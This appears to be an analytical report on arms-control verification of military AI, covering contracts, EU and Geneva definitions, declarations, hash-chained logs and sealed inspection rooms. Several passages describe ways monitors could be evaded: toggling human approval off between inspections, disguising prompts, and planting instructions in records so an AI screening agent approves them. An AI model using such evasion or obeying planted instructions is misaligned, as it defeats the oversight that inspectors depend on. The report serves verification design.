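OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) argues that this arrangement is easier to enforce than Anthropic's. OpenAI runs its models only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as drones, and controls the safety software around them, including classifiers that it can update. Its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the government. OpenAI says this will let it "independently verify" that nobody uses its models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

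The contract allows "all lawful purposes". It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says later changes to those rules would not loosen the contract. On March 2 it announced added wording that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. It also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services. OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

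In an internal memo that leaked to The Information, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and some of the public messaging about the deal "straight up lies". He runs a competitor that had just lost the Pentagon's business, and the memo is reportedly dated February 27, before OpenAI published its explanation and added the new wording. His criticism is therefore weak evidence about the final terms, but there are other reasons for doubt.

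OpenAI does not specify who receives the classifiers' results, whether its cleared staff may read flagged prompts, or whom they may tell. Claude Gov also scored prompts, but Anthropic never saw the scores. If OpenAI's staff see its classifiers' results, the company has information about classified use that Anthropic lacked. Otherwise, OpenAI may be able to block some requests without learning much about what the military is doing.

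The ban on edge devices also restricts less than OpenAI suggests. A model in a data center can assign tasks to drones that fly themselves, as several of the Pentagon contest's entrants planned, although OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device itself. Requiring cloud-only use rules out only a model that keeps working when the connection fails.

OpenAI's control over its filters is also in tension with the case against Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, complains that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". OpenAI claims "full discretion" over safety software that it can update while the military is using the model, which is more immediate control than Anthropic had. The Pentagon may trust OpenAI more, or that discretion may be narrower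 in practice than it sounds.

OpenAI would have no reason to report the strike-planning assistant even if it enforced every term perfectly, because planning a lawful strike for a commander to approve does not cross any of its red lines.

### Whether a rival state would believe the records

A foreign government would have to trust that a supplier's records were complete and that the supplier was free to disclose them. Neither is likely for classified work. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting. Employees with clearances may be able to read secret records, but they could face prosecution for giving them to a foreign inspector without permission. The inspector would therefore see only what the US government had agreed to release.

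Governments can also pressure suppliers. Before the deadline for accepting its terms, the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the supply chain designation and with the Defense Production Act, which it said could compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions. Trump then threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out. Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk a designation. China would have good reason to doubt a clean report from a company in that position. The United States would likewise doubt one from Alibaba or DeepSeek, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support the state's intelligence work.

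Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the other side is breaking an agreement, and that a government that was breaking it could still obtain a clean report from its suppliers 80% of the time. A government that was complying would always get one. After a clean report, the rival should still put the chance of a violation at

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7} \approx 26\%$$

The report would hardly reduce the rival's suspicion. A supplier's report that its own government had broken the agreement would be much more credible, because the company would risk losing its contracts and possibly being prosecuted. But few companies would take that risk, and an agreement could not depend on such reports.

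Technical measures could solve part of the problem. A supplier could publish a hash of its log every day, so that nobody could alter old entries unnoticed. Cankaya and colleagues propose devices on the network cables that could check whether the log covers all the traffic at a declared site. Neither measure would detect requests to an open-weight model on an undeclared computer.

Disclosing only the volume of use would keep the prompts secret, but volumes can be sensitive too. A sudden rise in requests from Central Command might have warned Iran that an attack was coming. The United States could release the figures a year late to avoid this, but a rival would then have to wait a year for any sign of a violation.

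## Whether an agreement should cover models or deployed systems

A supplier can report forbidden uses only if the parties to an agreement have defined those uses. The parties would first have to choose a covered object, the thing their rules apply to, such as a model, a deployed system, a computing site or an act. The relief assistant and the strike-planning assistant are a good test of any definition because they run on the same unmodified model. A useful definition would restrict the strike-planning assistant but not the relief assistant.

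### The EU's separate rules for models and systems

The *EU AI Act* (2024) has rules for both models and systems. A general-purpose model is one that "displays significant generality" and can perform many tasks. An AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as recommendations or decisions. *Recital 97*, an explanatory note to the law, adds that a model becomes part of a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The rules for models still apply after that. The European Commission considers these definitions sufficient to cover agents, so agents have no separate category.

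The Act does not apply to AI systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion mentions only systems, whereas the exemptions for scientific research and testing before sale mention both systems and models. So on a literal reading, a developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU must follow the rules for models even if an air force is one of its customers. It must document the model and, if the model is among the most capable, test it for serious risks. These duties are the same whichever assistant uses the model.

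The rules for systems do distinguish between the two assistants, based on how they are used. Under Recital 24 (European Union, 2024), a civilian product leaves the Act's scope when an armed force uses it for military purposes, with or without modification. A military system enters the scope when someone uses it for humanitarian purposes, even temporarily. The relief assistant might even count as high-risk, because the listed areas include access to essential services. The strike planner, which an arms control agreement would be meant to cover, would face no system rules, because the EU considers public international law a better framework for the use of lethal force.

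Even within one legal system, purposes are hard to separate. Verfassungsblog, a German site on constitutional law, predicts that national security, which the Act excludes, will be hard to distinguish from public security, which it covers. For example, an intelligence agency and a police force might run the same search on the same data.

The Act has been in force since August 2024, but many of its rules do not apply yet. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that a May 2026 deal postponed the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as essential services and law enforcement from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The EU adopted the amending law in July.

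### American laws and other treaties

California's and New York's frontier-model laws cover models only. California's, which took effect in January 2026, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Both require developers to take steps such as publishing a safety plan and reporting serious incidents, and neither regulates what a military customer connects to the model.

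California's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out lawful activity by the federal government. Another exception covers harm that a model causes together with other software, if the model did not "materially contribute" to it. Lawyers applying that exception to the Minab strike would have to establish what Claude contributed, which is still in dispute.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, again those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, two days before companies would have had to comply. The rule exempted open-weight models, so a foreign air force could have built both assistants on one without a license.

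The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024, covers activities during the life of an AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It excludes matters of national defense, so it would not apply to an air force's strike planner, though it could apply to a civilian agency's relief assistant.

Draft treaties on advanced AI do not exclude armed forces, but no government has adopted one. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would allow both assistants, as would Baker and colleagues' example of a limit on specialized military models. None of these laws or proposals would stop an armed force from using a permitted commercial model to plan strikes.

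### The Geneva definition of an autonomous weapon

The UN talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons deal directly with military systems. On September 4, 2026, a group of government experts agreed by consensus on a definition of these weapons, which the legal scholar Aurel Sari analyzes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The definition covers a combination of weapons and "technological components operating together" that can identify, select and attack a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

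An earlier draft, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required a "functionally integrated combination". Sari gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not have been functionally integrated with it, but the two could be "operating together". The chair of the talks, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, said the new wording had the same meaning. Sari doubts this. In a network of sensors, analysis software and weapons, a different component may find the target each time, so it may be impossible to say in advance which components make up the weapon.

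A commercial language model that summarizes reports for such a network might count as part of an autonomous weapon. Sari points out that states might then have to include components like this when they review the legality of new weapons, as Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires. The United States has not ratified that protocol.

The strike-planning assistant seems to fall outside the definition, because a commander chooses the plan and orders the attack. But the definition depends on what a system can do. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said before the report was adopted that the group had considered and rejected proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function.

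Suppose the assistant can send orders to armed drones, and its scaffold holds each order until an officer approves it. An administrator can turn off the approval step by changing one setting. A literal reading of the definition could already cover this system, along with many others that armed forces describe as under human control. If only the current settings counted, a party could keep the system outside the definition until it changed them.

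In den Bosch also clarified that "specific group of targets" in the text means targets that personnel have picked themselves, such as a particular formation. A system that chooses its own targets within a category is not excluded. The wording of an order could therefore matter for drones that take orders in ordinary language. "Attack those four launchers" names a specific group, while "attack any launcher in the valley" leaves the choice to the system. The same drones and model could carry out both orders.

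On November 21, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to draw up an international instrument on autonomous weapons over the next two years. They chose the word "elaboration" after some countries objected to "negotiate", according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express. They have not decided whether the instrument will be legally binding, and the United States and Russia are reluctant to accept binding rules. Russia said at a September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

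In den Bosch's summary of the agreed elements at that meeting includes human control, risk reduction and accountability, but not inspections. Türkiye put on record that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data. The parties may therefore adopt a definition based on what software can do, but give one another no way to examine the software.

### Defining a weapon by its purpose

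The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows how a treaty can define a weapon by its purpose. Under its general purpose criterion, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds "types and quantities" consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack. A water-treatment plant can therefore lawfully hold chlorine, which would be a chemical weapon if put in a bomb.

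The convention also lists chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection, but the ban extends beyond the list. In 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. The parties did not add Novichoks to the list until the following year, but the general purpose criterion already covered them.

A similar clause for AI could ban any system intended for a forbidden purpose, whatever model it used. It would allow the relief assistant and would also cover future models. But purpose is much harder to infer from software than from chemicals. If a plant stored 100 times as much chlorine as it needed, inspectors would have reason to ask why. They could infer little about an owner's intentions from the number of copies of a model, and an operator can change a system's purpose in minutes.

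The types of software connected to the model are more informative, because a relief staff has no use for weapons-planning software. But an air force can use such software lawfully. The Chemical Weapons Convention works partly because its parties agreed that nobody may use poison as a method of warfare. States have no such agreement about air strikes on military targets, so to restrict the strike-planning assistant they would have to ban planning strikes with certain kinds of AI. The definition would then again have to describe the software. A definition by purpose alone would suit an act that states might reject altogether, such as launching nuclear weapons without a human decision.

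Laws can also infer purpose from documents. The EU AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that its provider specifies in instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This works for a company that has to advertise its product, but an armed force that builds its own scaffold writes its own documents and can keep them secret.

### Four possible covered objects

| Covered object | What it catches | What it misses | How a party could escape | Evidence of a breach |
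|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Models above a limit on ability or training | Military use of permitted models | Stay just below the limit and improve the scaffold | Training records, chip logs, test scores, fingerprints |
| **Deployed system** | Forbidden connections between AI and military data or weapons | Dangerous models that nobody has connected yet | Split the system, or have staff carry results between its parts | Settings, permissions and logs, mostly on secret networks |
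| **Computing site** | Large training runs and heavy use | Small deployments, including many planning staffs | Use small or undeclared sites | Chip sales, power use, satellite images |
| **Act or purpose** | Forbidden conduct with any software | Preparations, if the rule covers only acts | Claim a permitted purpose or deny responsibility | Visible damage, but intent only in secret records |

Evidence is easiest to collect about computing sites, but a data center's power use would not show whether it was being used to plan military strikes or relief deliveries.

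The best choice in the table depends on the parties' aim. Rules for models suit parties that fear a particular ability, and a limit on total computing power requires rules for sites. To restrict strike planning with ordinary commercial models, the parties would have to cover either the deployed system or the act of planning strikes. A rule about the act would also apply to older software and human planners, unless the parties exempted them.

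### A model plus its declared tools and permissions

A mixed definition could cover any system in which a language model can use a listed tool, such as weapons-planning software, a target database or a weapon's controls. Each party would declare its covered systems and their permissions, for instance whether the model may only read target records, may draft orders or may also send them. The definition would cover the strike-planning assistant but not the relief assistant, with its route planner and supply orders. It would apply to any language model, so replacing the base model would not change whether a system is covered.

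*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) similarly concludes that a company providing an AI agent should first make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The first three would also be useful in a treaty declaration. But a company has an incentive to make its inventory complete because it needs to show that it complies with the law, whereas an armed force might want to leave out its most useful connections.

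A party could also comply with the wording and still use AI to plan strikes. It could put the language model in one program and the weapons-planning software in another, and have an officer copy text between them. Neither program would be covered, because the model could not call a listed tool. The parties could treat programs as one system whenever the output of one reaches the other, even through a person. That rule would cover this arrangement, but it would have the same problem as "operating together" in the Geneva definition, because it could also cover weather stations, email and almost everything else a headquarters uses.

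Lists of tools would also go out of date. A general route planner can match aircraft with targets if the operator supplies the right data. Codex can use many of the programs on a computer through a single tool that runs commands, and the UK AI Security Institute has observed GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra building their own tools. An agent without weapons-planning software might therefore write some.

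Defining a system by what it can reach would be more durable. The parties could cover any AI system that can read target records or send orders to weapons, however it does so. Even an agent that writes its own planner cannot give itself access to a target database if the network enforces its permissions properly. The definition would still miss cases where staff type target coordinates into an assistant by hand, though that would be slow for a campaign with hundreds of targets a day.

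The parties would also have to decide whether to include other kinds of AI, such as Maven's vision models. An agreement covering all software with access to targets would include decades-old planning programs.

A recent EU ban shows another way to combine purpose with ability. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment to the AI Act, prohibits AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. A provider may not sell a system intended for this, or one without adequate safeguards for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A user breaks the rule only by using a system to produce such images. Developers may still build models that can edit images.

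Under a similar treaty rule, companies could sell general-purpose models but not strike planners, and would have to take reasonable steps to prevent customers from turning the models into strike planners. However, regulators can recognize what an image depicts, but they may mistake a disguised strike plan for a delivery schedule. Suppliers also cannot be expected to prevent a conversion on a classified network they cannot access.

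### When a changed scaffold makes a new system

If the parties approve or declare a system, they need a rule for when a later change requires a new declaration. The EU has separate rules for models and systems. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on the duties of a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation.

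Military fine-tuning would usually fall far below that threshold. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on US military documents with fewer than $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ operations. A common estimate of the original training is six operations per weight for each token of text. For a model with 8 billion weights and the 36 trillion tokens that Qwen's developers reported, this gives

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.6 \times 10^{13}) \approx 1.7 \times 10^{24}$$

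The EU threshold is a third of that, which is almost 400 times as much as the military training used. Under a treaty that used the same threshold, the military version would therefore count as the same model, even though its weights and fingerprint had changed.

For systems, the EU AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Routine updates do not count, which keeps the rule manageable. But under an agreement with the same rule, a state could describe many possible changes in its first declaration and then present later ones as planned.

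Gradual changes are harder to classify. An agent that saves notes from earlier tasks may start to behave differently even if nobody edits its software. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the EU AI Act's requirements if nobody can trace how their behavior has drifted. A treaty that required every declared system to keep behaving as it did when inspected would have the same problem.

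The table applies three possible rules to changes to the relief assistant. The second rule uses the EU's idea of a change in purpose but leaves out the EU's military exclusion.

| Change | New fingerprint of the weights? | New purpose? | New access to targets or weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff add today's road reports | No | No | No |
| The supplier delivers a new model | Yes | No | No |
| Engineers connect a target database | No | Probably | Yes |
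| Engineers let the assistant send orders to armed drones | No | Yes | Yes |
| An officer types in targets and asks for flight routes | No | Yes | No |

A fingerprint rule would require a new declaration for an ordinary update but not for the three changes with military significance. Under a purpose rule, inspectors could identify all three if they knew the purpose, which is the hardest thing to establish. An access rule would not cover the officer who types in targets, but inspectors could apply it to a record of permissions without judging anyone's intentions.

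The number of declarations matters too. Users of the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal had built more than 100,000 agents by April 2026. If each agent changed once a month, a rule that treated every change as a new system would produce about 3,300 declarations a day. A rule that covered only changes giving an agent new access to target records or weapons would probably produce very few from that unclassified portal.

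## Declaring and inspecting military AI deployments

Any rule about deployed systems would require each party to declare its covered systems, and the other parties would need a way to check the declarations. Arms control has precedents for inspecting objects that look alike but serve different purposes. Those objects were slow to convert from one use to another, but an operator can change a scaffold in minutes. Some researchers have therefore proposed that record-keeping continue between inspections.

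### What a declaration would list

A declaration would have to cover whatever distinguishes the strike-planning assistant from the relief assistant. An entry for the strike planner might look like this:

| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Model fingerprint | Hash of the base model's weights and of any fine-tuning file loaded with them |
| Scaffold version | Hash of the instructions, code and settings |
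| Data categories | Target records, imagery, weather |
| Tools | Weapons-planning software, route planner |
| Permissions | May read target records and draft orders, but not send them |
| Human approval points | A commander approves each strike; two named administrators can change this step |
| Limits on use | One region; vehicles and air defenses only |
| Shutdown | The duty officer can stop the assistant at any time |

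Some of these items resemble the elements of human control discussed in the Geneva talks. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the draft text on autonomous weapons called for a responsible chain of command, a way to deactivate the weapon, and limits on the type of target, the area, the time and the number of attacks. It also called for assurance that only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission limits. A declaration could name the people with the power to make those changes.

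An armed force would not have to reveal every entry at once. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, suggests requiring each party to report its models and scaffolds as cryptographic commitments, giving an independent body a hash of each file but not the file itself.

A plain hash can give away more than its owner intends. If a rival knew everything in a settings file except whether the approval step was on or off, it could hash both versions and see which one matched. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number $r$ to the file $f$ before hashing:

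$$h = H(f \,\|\, r)$$

The operator keeps $r$ secret until an inspector checks the file. The hash then proves what the party declared, but not what the party is running.

### What inspectors could check on a visit

The SALT II treaty of 1979 limited US and Soviet heavy bombers, although the same type of aircraft can do other jobs. According to the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists, such an aircraft was exempt only if it had "functionally related observable differences" indicating that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The lack of a bomb bay might have counted as such a difference, unlike a different color of paint. Neither side ratified the treaty, but both honored it until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

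Negotiators could require a similar physical difference between AI deployments. A declared assistant's computers might have no cable to any network that carries orders to weapons. Or they might receive data over a fiber with a laser at one end and only a light sensor at the other, so that nothing can travel back. An inspector could check either arrangement without reading any software. Such a requirement would work better for software that controls drones than for the strike-planning assistant, because an officer can carry a plan to another computer by hand.

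Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at a US government laboratory, describe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* how inspectors under the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles told the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25. The missiles looked the same but carried different warheads, so inspectors measured the neutrons that each one gave off. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no comparable test that experts would all accept. To tell the two assistants apart, which share the same weights, inspectors would have to examine the data, tools and permissions.

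In diplomacy, managed access means letting inspectors in while limiting what they see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host state may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection, and inspectors must be as unobtrusive as their task allows. The convention's rules for surprise visits also let the host log off its computers. That would remove most of the evidence at a targeting headquarters, whereas inspectors at a chemical plant can still take samples.

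Inspectors would probably have time to visit only some of the deployments. Suppose a state declares 200, of which 10 break the rules, and inspectors choose 20 at random. The chance that they visit at least one of the 10 is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{190}{20}}{\binom{200}{20}} \approx 66\%$$

The fraction is the chance that all 20 visits go to the 190 compliant deployments. Inspectors would have to make 51 visits to have a 95% chance of visiting at least one of the 10 noncompliant deployments. If the state leaves those 10 out of its declaration, that chance is zero, even if inspectors visit every deployment on the list.

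To find undeclared deployments, other states would need intelligence or a whistleblower. They would also need the right to demand a surprise visit, which the chemical weapons treaty calls a challenge inspection. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively easy to set up, but unlikely to be reliable for small deployments because so few people need to know about them. A planning staff might need to tell only a handful of administrators.

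### Why a single visit is not enough

The 66% figure also depends on the 10 deployments still breaking the rules when inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors could partly rely on violations lasting that long. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a 2024 survey, lists tasks such as counting the warheads on a missile and confirming that a state has converted or eliminated a weapon system. A crew could not remove extra warheads or convert a weapon system while inspectors wait at the gate, but an administrator could restore an AI assistant's declared settings in that time.

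Suppose an operator turns off the approval step at 2 a.m. and turns it back on 40 minutes later. An inspector who comes at noon will find every fingerprint correct. Even an unannounced visit at a random time that day would have only a 3% chance of falling within those 40 minutes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today but says it takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

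Nuclear treaties sometimes added continuous monitoring. For about two decades, American inspectors were stationed outside a Russian missile factory and could X-ray any container large enough to hold a banned missile. Every missile had to leave through a gate, so the inspectors did not need to see the production line. For an AI deployment, the nearest equivalent to the gate is the set of cables connecting the computers to everything else.

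To detect the 40-minute change, inspectors would need a record with several properties:

- It covers every change to the model, scaffold, data connections and permissions, with a time that the operator cannot falsify.
- It links each model call and tool call to the settings in force at that moment.
- It covers every route by which data can enter or leave.
- The operator keeps the original files until inspectors have had a chance to ask for them.
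- Nobody can remove an entry unnoticed.

Software can provide the last property by including each entry's hash in the next one. If $c_n$ is the content of entry $n$ and $t_n$ is its time, then

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\|\, c_n \,\|\, t_n)$$

An operator who deleted the 2 a.m. entry would have to recompute every later hash, and the new hashes would not match those the inspectors already held. The inspectors could ask for the files behind that entry and see that the approval step was off.

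### A monitored perimeter around the computers

Cankaya's paper describes how two hostile states could keep such a record at a data center. The design adds a sealed audit room to two of Cankaya's earlier proposals, hashing devices on the network cables and exact re-runs of the model:

1. **Capture.** Simple devices on the cables into a group of AI servers hash all the traffic without interpreting it.
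2. **Commitment.** The hashes travel to the other state over a glass fiber that splits in two, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is leaving. The operator keeps the original data on site.
3. **Challenge.** Weeks or years later, the other state picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
4. **Re-run.** The operator enters the data into a sealed room in its own data center. Three sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, check the data against the hashes and run the model again.
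5. **Screening.** Software in the room checks whether the model and scaffold are on an approved list and whether the use is a forbidden one.
6. **Result.** If the computers agree, they release a minimal result, such as a list of the hashes that passed.

An operator who cannot produce the data fails the challenge. If a re-run gives a different output, the two sides investigate, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault.

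Neither side has to trust the other's chips, which matters because nuclear researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides would trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A piece of fused glass fiber is much easier to inspect. The delay also makes cheating harder, because inspectors can screen old records with newer software, and a cheat would have to guess what that software will detect.

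Cankaya considers using an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to catch. The strike-planning assistant would be an example if an agreement banned AI strike planning. The commitment to the scaffold would help, because if the scaffold replaced "target" with "delivery point" before each request, the committed files would include the list of replacements, and the screening software could reverse them. But the operator could instead make the replacements on an officer's own computer, outside the perimeter, and the record would then contain only the disguised text.

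Screening for purpose is also the least developed step. Cankaya suggests AI agents could read the records and give a verdict. In one demonstration, an agent based on Claude took readings such as power and memory use and judged whether servers were training or running a model, and how large the model was. That is much easier than recognizing a strike plan. An operator could also plant instructions in the records for the agent to approve them. How to make such agents robust is still an open question.

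Random checks could also miss a rare violation. If a military staff used 100 of a million requests to plan one strike, 3,000 checks would have only a 26% chance of catching any of those requests.

The paper is a working draft that invites corrections. Its scheme, like others of this kind, covers only sites the other state knows about. Baker and colleagues think devices on cables, or security features built into chips, might eventually support rules on small deployments too, but inspectors would still have to find the machines.

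*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure hardware that could prove where a model is running. A state could use it to show that its civilian AI systems run only in known civilian data centers, and therefore not in weapons. This would not work for a model that anyone can download. The paper also considers putting the hardware in drones to verify what limits are built into their software, but describes this as more speculative.

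### Sealed records of attacks

An agreement could instead require records of attacks, which are far fewer than model calls. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed this for armed drones and other remotely controlled weapons. Gubrud and Altmann considered it virtually impossible to prove that a weapon's software has no autonomous option, and thought that making a remotely controlled weapon autonomous might take no more than a software switch. They therefore proposed checking afterwards whether a person had controlled each attack.

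The operator's console records the video and data on the screen, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander. A "glass box", a device whose hardware and software are public, hashes this record and adds the time. The console sends the result to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately logs when the weapon fires. The state keeps the records, and inspectors from a treaty organization periodically collect the hashes.

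If someone later suspects that a weapon acted on its own, the organization asks for the record and checks it against the hash. The time of the command must be earlier than the time of firing. The console's code in the weapon's glass box is evidence that the console and the weapon were in contact.

In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) adds that a state could wait months before handing over a record, though probably not much longer than a year. The organization could choose attacks at random or ask about suspicious ones, such as an attack by a swarm that splits into more groups than its operators could plausibly control. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already record remotely controlled attacks. The glass boxes still need development and testing, and nobody has systematically studied how a state might cheat.

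The strike-planning assistant is used before anyone reaches a weapon's controls, so the record would have to start earlier to cover it. It would also have to include the prompt, the retrieved target records, the model's output and the time the officer spent reviewing them. Investigators of the Minab strike would need much the same details.

A hash proves that nobody has changed a record since the glass box sealed it, but not that the record was true at the time. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command. A click on "approve" reveals little about whether the officer considered the decision.

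Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander making that decision to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment or target recognition. An officer who relied on Maven's detections or ranked options would not meet this standard, so armed forces that use such platforms would be unlikely to accept it.

Weapons that destroy themselves in an attack are another difficulty, because nobody can collect a glass box from them afterwards. Altmann suggests having them send their data to the control station before impact. Much of modern warfare relies on such weapons. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such weapon, a Tomahawk missile, hit the school in Minab.

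### What armed forces would object to

Armed forces would object that all these records could expose their targets, methods and weaknesses. Releasing only hashes of the records at first, and the originals after a delay, would partly address the concern about targets. A delay works for a truck that has since moved, but a bunker stays where it is, and a record of how analysts found it could endanger a source for decades. The parties could exempt some records, but a party that cheated would then hide its violations among them.

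The number of hashes could also reveal a rise in activity, just as the volume of requests to a supplier could. The operator could hide this by sending the same number of hashes every hour, using meaningless data to make up the difference.

A declaration also reveals methods. An enemy who learned that one commander approves every strike might try to cut that commander's communications or overwhelm the headquarters with decoys. The parties could limit the damage by declaring broad categories, such as "a person approves each strike", and leaving the details in committed files for inspectors to check in the sealed room. Information could still leak from the room, because a rival's computer could signal one bit each time it deliberately returned a wrong result. Cankaya proposes limiting how many such faults the two sides tolerate.

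Declaring a model's fingerprint could help a rival find the model's weaknesses. Anyone can compute the fingerprint of a public open-weight model, so a rival could look up the declared fingerprint, download the matching model and practice writing false reports that mislead it. Adding a random number to the file before computing the fingerprint prevents the lookup, but then only the computers in the sealed room could check the model against an approved list.

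False alarms may be as serious a problem as leaks. A hardware error can cause a hash mismatch. The agreement would soon collapse if the parties treated every mismatch as cheating, but accepting every excuse would leave cheats with little risk of being caught. Cankaya thinks the parties need to agree on a series of steps that ends in a clear finding of error or malice, but leaves the design of those steps to others.

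These answers are more convincing for a large data center far from the fighting than for a headquarters in a war zone. A data center has guards, a fixed set of cables and room for the extra equipment. At a headquarters, inspectors would need equipment throughout the targeting network, an obstacle that Harack and colleagues identified.

### Steps short of a treaty

The political conditions for inspections are poor. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026. These counts give minor and major agreements equal weight, but they suggest that states rarely accept inspections even for weapons that are easier to inspect than software.

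States could begin with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. Fujimoto and Benz think these measures may suit AI better than limits for now, because governments are still working out what they want from it. In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto proposes building on the Vienna Document, under which members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe exchange information about their major weapons, including photographs. Altmann would extend this kind of exchange to remotely controlled weapons and add visits to bases and military exercises.

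A photograph of a server would reveal little about its use, so states exchanging information about military AI would need to share something else. They could describe which decisions they reserve for people, or agree on how to warn each other when a system malfunctions. Arguello, in *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, also proposes checks before a state buys military AI, such as whether anyone can audit the product. A buyer could require logs in the contract, which would create some of the records that a later agreement might need.

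A state can also take steps on its own to prove that it is keeping a promise, without a treaty that obliges it to do so. *Verification without a treaty*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this "demonstrative verification". Altmann suggests that sealed attack records could serve this purpose if a trusted intermediary held the hashes. A state accused of an unlawful autonomous attack could then release its record, and the intermediary could confirm that nobody had altered it.

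So far, governments have mainly held talks. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, the UN General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on military AI in 2026. These took place in Geneva in June. UNIDIR (2026) also discussed confidence-building measures with a center at Tsinghua University in Beijing that takes part in an unofficial US-Chinese dialogue.

A modest next step would be to invite foreign observers to an exercise in which military staff use their planning assistant on invented targets. The host could show the approval step and the shutdown procedure without exposing real intelligence. Observers would still not know whether the staff would keep using the approval step in wartime.
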